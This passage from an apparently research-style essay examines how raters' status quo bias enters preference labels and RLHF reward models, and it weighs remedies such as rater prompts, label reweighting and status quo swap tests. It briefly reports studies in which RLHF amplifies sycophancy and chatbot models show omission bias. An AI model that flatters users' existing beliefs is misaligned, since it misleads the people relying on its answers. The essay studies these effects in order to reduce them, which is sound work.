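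Raters could also misread the question as asking whether the fact would change a stubborn opponent's mind. People who strongly dislike a practice are hard to persuade of anything in its favour, so a rater might answer "no" for every argument. The prompt therefore asks whether the fact would support the conclusion, and the instructions should explain the difference. Other raters may answer "yes" for A because they believe hospitals usually adopt good policies. They may be right, in which case they have identified a premise that A should have stated.

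### How a prompt can push raters too far

Return to the invented figures in which A wins 64% of comparisons when opt-in is current and 52% when opt-out is, while raters without status quo bias would choose A about 58% of the time. Suppose a prompt makes raters think of objections to A, and that this lowers A's log-odds by 0.3 whichever policy is current, much as reasons against an event lowered the German students' estimates after both anchors. Then A wins

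logistic(0.575 − 0.3) = 56.8% when opt-in is current

logistic(0.080 − 0.3) = 44.5% when opt-out is current

The prompt leaves the status quo bias in place and adds a second bias, against A. The gap between the two conditions is still about 12 points, and the status quo term is still 0.248. A developer who looked only at raters in the opt-in condition might think the prompt had worked, because A falls there from 64% to about 57%, close to the unbiased 58%.

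A different prompt might make raters suspicious of the current policy, whichever it is. If it lowered the log-odds of the current policy's argument by 0.4, the status quo term would become 0.248 − 0.4 = −0.152. A would win 54.4% of the time when opt-in is current and 61.8% when opt-out is. Raters would be marking arguments down for defending the existing policy. The gap would shrink from 12 points to about 7 but reverse direction, so the developer has to check its direction as well as its size.

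Prompts can also hide real differences in quality. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) describes AI judges that favoured answers that looked well cited, even when the content was the same. With the strictest prompts, the commercial judges never picked the worse-cited answer and still got at least 93% of clear cases right. But when two answers both reach the correct conclusion and one supports it more completely, a judge trained to ignore superficial signs of support may call a tie.

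Moral arguments often share a conclusion and differ only in their reasoning. A rater could see "opt-in is right because most hospitals use it" beside a full defence of opt-in. If a prompt makes raters suspicious of both, they may rate the two as equally bad. Developers should therefore include such pairs and check that raters still prefer the better argument.

Raters may also treat a fault in one argument as proof that the other side is right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people checking AI answers, tried to prevent this through its instructions. Participants could ask an assistant to argue for each of two possible answers, and the researchers warned them that both arguments might have problems. The researchers then asked them whether finding a problem with the argument for one choice proved the other choice correct, and the right answer was no. A similar question before a rating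 session could check whether raters understand that a leap in Argument A doesn't show that opt-out is right, or that Argument B is any good.

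## Whether reward models inherit the remaining bias

Even a good remedy will probably leave some bias in raters' labels. A reward model is likely to learn that bias, because training only teaches it to predict which answer raters chose. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this process with simulated labels and simple games, but nobody appears to have tested a reward model for status quo bias or existence bias.

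### From a biased vote to a biased reward

In the running example, the votes contain a status quo term of 0.248. The Bradley-Terry model treats log-odds as differences between scores, so the term becomes part of the rewards. If the prompt includes the background note, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by 0.575 when opt-in is the current policy and by 0.080 when opt-out is. The reward model therefore learns to give about a quarter of a point extra to whichever argument defends the current policy.

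Without such a note, raters still know which policy applies where they live. If they all live under opt-in, the reward model learns a lead of 0.575 for A, and nothing in the data shows that 0.248 of it comes from the local policy. A user in an opt-out country would then get answers that lean towards opt-in.

Collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias. With 100 votes under each note, the estimate of the status quo term is centred on 0.248 with a margin of error of about 0.28, so the term could be zero. With 10,000 votes, the margin falls to about 0.03, but the estimate is still centred on 0.248.

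Unlike status quo bias, random mistakes can't reverse the order of two arguments in a large sample. Suppose that raters have no status quo bias, that 58% of them would choose A over B, and that a tenth of all votes are careless coin flips. A then gets 57.2% of the votes. A small sample might put B ahead by chance, but a large one will show A in front. The coin flips shrink A's lead slightly, and more data won't restore it. With status quo bias, an argument that would win 48% of its comparisons on the merits wins 54% when the policy it defends is current.

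Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, draw the same distinction for the effects of stressful work. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on rewards learned from people's judgements.) They propose, but have not shown, that long periods under distressing conditions change what raters reward. If these changes are independent and centred on a stable judgement, they average out like noise. Averaging does not remove the effect of a state that is persistently common and pushes votes in one direction, even when raters never influence each other. Raters who work under the same conditions may also shift together, in which case each extra label adds less information than it seems to.

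Status quo bias can appear without stress, but tiredness could make it worse if tired raters stop asking what an argument leaves out. This is difficult to check because datasets usually don't record how long a rater had been working or what they had already read. A developer who stores rater identities and times could calculate the status quo term separately for the first and last hour of a shift.

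### How training can enlarge the bias

The developer next trains a language model to earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Suppose two arguments are equally good, but one gets an extra 0.248 for defending the current policy. Suppose also that the language model starts by writing each of them half the time. If training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, the model will write the favoured argument with probability

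logistic(0.248 / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the result is 56%, the same as the share of raters who prefer that argument. With λ = 0.1, it is 92%. A weak penalty can therefore turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. Real training may stop well short of this theoretical optimum, and it enlarges deserved differences in reward in the same way.

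In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this mechanism for sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. To a first approximation, a model becomes more sycophantic if answers that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than answers that don't. They also work out when bias in the raters' preferences creates this reward gap. In their computational experiments, reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. The same reasoning should apply to answers that defend current policies, although they did not study those.

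Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. For status quo bias, a developer might subtract 0.248 from the reward of any argument that defends the existing arrangement. The developer would get this number from a status quo swap, but the same penalty may not suit every topic. If raters were strongly attached to their donation policy and indifferent to library fines, a single penalty would be too small for the donation policy and would bias the model against the existing fines.

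### Where language models get moral biases

Language models already show a related bias in moral decisions. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with 285 people from a representative US sample. In moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more often than the people did, a tendency called omission bias. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) gives an example close to organ donation. When asked whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health, the models leaned towards the status quo.

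Some of the dilemmas were about helping others, such as whether to leave a job you hate but that helps many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only required carrying on as before.

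Two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, confirmed the omission bias and found that most of the models also favoured the answer "no". Cheung and colleagues used everyday dilemmas from Reddit and asked about a behaviour and then its opposite. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

Omission bias often looks like status quo bias because doing nothing usually preserves the current state, as when someone stays in a job. But in the dilemma about the injured deer, doing nothing lets the friend kill it, so inaction leads to a change. The results therefore make status quo bias in models more plausible, but they don't measure it directly.

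To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of the model Llama 3.1. One had only been through pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Another had also been fine-tuned into a chatbot. The third, Centaur, had instead been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases. Dolan quotes Maier's conclusion that asking people how much they like a model's responses is not enough to detect or avoid such biases.

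Fine-tuning a chatbot usually includes training on both example answers and preferences, so this comparison doesn't show that preference labels caused the bias. It also covers only one family of models.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached a different conclusion by swapping the fine-tuning data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model three times on each dataset, with different random settings, and measured 32 cognitive biases. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their fine-tuning data. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

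The two findings may be compatible. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates hidden tendencies, which fine-tuning then strengthens or weakens, so chatbot training might have brought out a tendency that pretrained Llama already had but did not show. Neither study isolates the effect of preference labels, though. Itzhak and colleagues swapped example instructions and answers.

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so pretraining affects rewards too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on different base models had systematically different values, even when they were trained on the same amount of preference data from the same source. So a reward model might have a status quo bias even if the raters have none.

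### What tests of reward models leave out

Recent research on bias in reward models is mostly about style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) deals with five stylistic biases, including preferences for long answers, many paragraphs and exclamation marks. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses three benchmarks that test whether reward models favour answers for superficial reasons. One consists of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, and the longer answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model could score perfectly on these tests and still favour whatever policy is in force, because none of them varies which policy that is.

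*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) comes closer, with tests on sycophancy and gender discrimination. It builds the reward from a rubric, which is a list of named qualities, each with a weight. If the rubric includes an undesirable behaviour, the developer can see how much that behaviour contributes to the reward and change its weight. The reward model also has less opportunity to learn a bias from the labels if the rubric leaves out the information the bias depends on.

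For moral arguments, a developer could include "defends the current policy" in the rubric and set its weight to zero. That would work only if the other entries didn't bring the bias back. An entry such as "is realistic" might bring it back, because an existing policy nearly always seems more realistic than a proposed one.

Tests of AI judges include something closer to the remedies for people. In their study of omission bias, Lee and colleagues tried four prompts on eight models, and three of the prompts resemble remedies described earlier:

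| What the model did before its final answer | Similar remedy for raters | Average omission bias |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned step by step | None | Fell |
| Gave a first answer, then argued against it | Consider the opposite | Rose |
| Imagined the dilemma with the opposite default | Reversal framing | Rose |
| Stated the relevant moral principle in one sentence | Writing the normative premise | Fell |

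Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already answered "no" uses its later reasoning to defend that answer, while a model that starts from a principle can apply it to both versions of a dilemma. This explanation fits the prompt to argue against a first answer better than the prompt to imagine the opposite default, because the second prompt didn't ask for a first answer. The results don't show that people would respond the same way, but they are a reason not to assume that a prompt that helps human raters will also help AI raters.

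The wording of a judge's answer can also hide or imitate a bias. When a model answers "no", it may be rejecting the proposal, favouring the word "no" or favouring the option in a certain position. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these effects using 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the bias towards "no" was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no bias towards either word, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model favoured the approving verdict by 0.42.

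In a status quo swap with an AI judge, the developer should therefore swap the order of the arguments and their labels as well as the background note, and ask half the time which argument is worse. Alternatively, the developer could let the judge answer in its own words. When Huang's models did this, two other models classified their decisions and agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored.

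### Giving suspect labels less weight

If biased labels reach the developer, the reward model could learn less from them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, used a language model as a detector. For each comparison, it estimated D, the probability that a cognitive bias had influenced the choice. The label's weight was then

w = logistic(k(t − D))

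where t is a threshold and k determines how sharply the weight falls around it. In the main experiment, t was 0.40 and k was 30. A label with D = 0.20 has a weight of almost 1, one with D = 0.40 has a weight of 0.5, and one with D = 0.50 has a weight of only 0.05.

The weight multiplies the difference in scores, so training minimises −log logistic(w(r_chosen − r_rejected)). When two answers start with equal scores, a label with a weight of 0.05 separates their scores a twentieth as strongly as a label with full weight. Three such labels for the wrong answer have a combined strength of 0.15, so one sound label with a weight near 1 outweighs them.

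Horter and colleagues tested the method mainly on a dataset from Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025). *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* presents the dataset, which contains 30,000 tests covering 30 biases, including status quo bias. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping, which they regarded as a social bias. They turned each remaining test into a choice between the least biased option, which they counted as correct, and the most biased one. They generated the labels for these pairs themselves, without human raters, typically three for the biased option and one for the correct option. They trained a reward model on the labels, used it to train a language model, and then tested the language model on 2,900 new questions.

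| Biased labels for each sound label | Correct after ordinary training | Correct after weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model was right 42.4% of the time. Weighted training therefore improved it even when five labels in six were wrong. Ordinary training can strongly enlarge a bias. When three labels in four were biased and the rest were correct, the trained model was right less than 2% of the time.

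Giving every label the same lower weight did not help, nor did random weights. The improvement depended on judging each choice separately. On a smaller dataset, when the weight depended only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, accuracy fell to 9.4%, about the same as with ordinary training. When the weight depended only on the chosen answer, accuracy reached 54.6%. A right answer to a question that tends to provoke a bias is an especially useful label, and the version based on the question discounted it. For organ donation, this means a developer shouldn't discount every comparison between A and B merely because the topic tends to provoke status quo bias.

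The method also depends on the detector's accuracy. For the 21 biases that the detector recognised with more than 85% accuracy, weighting improved the trained model by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, close to guessing, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also gave the detector 20 annotated examples of each bias, so that they could reverse its scores for any bias where it was systematically wrong.

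### Why moral arguments are harder to correct

Every question in these experiments had an option that the researchers counted as correct, and every biased label went to the other one. The detector only had to identify the more biased answer. In the donation example, an unbiased rater can also choose A, and that vote is stored identically to a biased rater's.

Suppose a perfect detector evaluates the votes from raters who read that opt-in is current. Of every 100 raters, 64 choose A, and about 58 would have done so without status quo bias. The correct estimate of D for a vote for A is therefore about 6 in 64, or 0.09. With the settings from the main experiment, this gives a weight of more than 0.999, so almost all of the bias passes into the reward. If the detector's estimate were 0.50 instead, every vote for A would have a weight of 0.05, and the 58 legitimate votes would have very little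 effect on the reward.

Weighting each vote for A by about 0.75 would give the right result here, but the developer can't calculate that weight without knowing how raters would have voted without the bias. That requires a status quo swap, and a developer who has run one can subtract the status quo term without a detector.

A detector might do better at finding is-ought leaps, because the leap is in the text. It could still make mistakes like Claude Opus 4's on the Aunt Dahlia argument. Developers should also test it on AI-written arguments, since *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) found that AI text uses "should" and "have to" less often than human writing. But finding a leap doesn't show why a rater voted for the argument containing it.

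Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model overrule people's stated preferences can be paternalistic, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown people to be less rational. This defence is stronger for errors about probability, where there is a correct answer, than for status quo bias, which can be hard to distinguish from a reasonable wish to avoid disruption.

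### Changing the task before collection

The alternative is to improve the labels by changing what raters do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this in a computer game and measured the effect on the learned reward. In the game, a vehicle lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules, then compared short stretches of driving.

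People can judge such routes by adding up the points collected so far or by asking how good the driver's decisions were. A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the goal might do well on points but badly on decisions. The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one standard or the other.

One group of participants saw each route's points total, another saw a measure of how far its decisions fell short of the best possible, and a control group saw neither. Each group had about 40 people. Each display clearly moved people's choices towards the standard it showed.

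Teaching people to calculate one of the two measures also worked, with ten people in each group. When participants trained on one game and then judged another, the training carried over for adding up points but not for judging decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder calculation tired people out, and the participants who had to do it reported more trouble concentrating.

The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes or about good decision-making. Each group had nine people. The effects were small, and only the question about outcomes had a statistically significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, one new question significantly moved people towards a standard it wasn't meant to encourage.

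Labels from the changed tasks usually produced better reward functions than ordinary labels, even when the change in people's choices was small. In one exception, people trained to add up points followed their instructions well, but the reward function learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. Researchers therefore can't tell how a remedy will change the reward function just by measuring how it changes raters' votes.

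The three methods roughly correspond to showing raters a written premise, teaching them to find missing premises, and adding a reversal or consider-the-opposite question. By that comparison, a written premise looks more promising than a reworded question. But the numbers in the game were facts, while a normative premise is partly somebody's guess about what an argument relies on. The researchers had also taught everyone the same scoring rules, whereas raters of moral arguments have no agreed rules.

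Correcting labels afterwards takes none of the raters' time and can improve existing data. But it can only use information that was already recorded, whereas changing the task can add new information. For example, if raters judge A's premise before voting, their answers can help the detector. A vote for A gives some grounds for suspicion if the rater called the premise absurd, but not if they found it reasonable.

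A developer could also cancel status quo bias without making any rater less biased. The developer would show half the raters a note saying that opt-in is current and the other half a note saying that opt-out is, then delete the notes from the stored prompts. A would get 58% of the combined votes, so the reward model would learn a lead of about 0.32, very close to the 0.328 that A has without the status quo term. As with counterbalancing the order, though, the reward model would still learn to reward A's leap.

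### One reward model for each remedy

To find out whether a remedy improves rewards as well as votes, a developer could train a separate reward model on the labels from each rating condition:

1. Randomly divide raters between ordinary rating, written premises, reversal questions and consider-the-opposite prompts. Counterbalance the order of arguments in every group.
2. Have all the groups judge the same pairs, with equal numbers of labels. Show half of each group each background note, and keep the note in the stored prompt.
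3. Train the reward models from the same base model with the same settings. Train an extra one on the ordinary labels with the weights proposed by Horter and colleagues.
4. Test every reward model on status quo swaps about topics that were not in its training data.

For each test topic, let A be the argument for one policy and B the argument for the other. The status quo term in the reward is

s = ½ × [(r_A − r_B when A's policy is current) − (r_A − r_B when B's policy is current)]

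A reward model that ignores which policy is current has a term of zero, no matter how strongly it prefers A. One that copied the running example exactly would have a term of 0.248.

Testing on new topics matters because a reward model could learn the bias in two ways. It might learn only to favour opt-in donation, in which case swaps about library fines would show no bias. Or it might learn to favour whatever the prompt describes as current, and the bias would spread to questions that no rater judged.

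Random voting can make the bias seem to shrink here too, so the test should again include pairs in which one argument is clearly better. If a remedy halves the status quo term and also halves the reward gap on those pairs, it has probably added noise without removing bias.

The sample size depends on topics more than votes, because a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. Suppose the developer wants to detect a fall in the average term from 0.248 to 0.124, and that the change varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.4. An 80% chance of detecting it requires

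(2.8 × 0.4 / 0.124)² ≈ 82 topics

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, as in the calculation for raters. The 0.4 is a guess that a pilot should replace. More topics won't remove the differences between training runs, so the developer should train several reward models for each condition. Itzhak and colleagues found that cognitive biases varied slightly more from run to run than other abilities did.

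The same reward models should also score the control arguments. A useful remedy would lower the reward for A but barely change the rewards for a careful defence of opt-in and for harmless omissions.

Computing power need not be a major obstacle. Horter and colleagues estimate that training one reward model and then a language model takes about 36 hours on two A10 graphics processors, which are modest by current standards. The labels would cost far more, so it makes sense to start by collecting only ordinary ratings. If those ratings show a clear status quo term but the reward models trained on them show none on new topics, the developer could stop there and look for the bias on the original topics instead.
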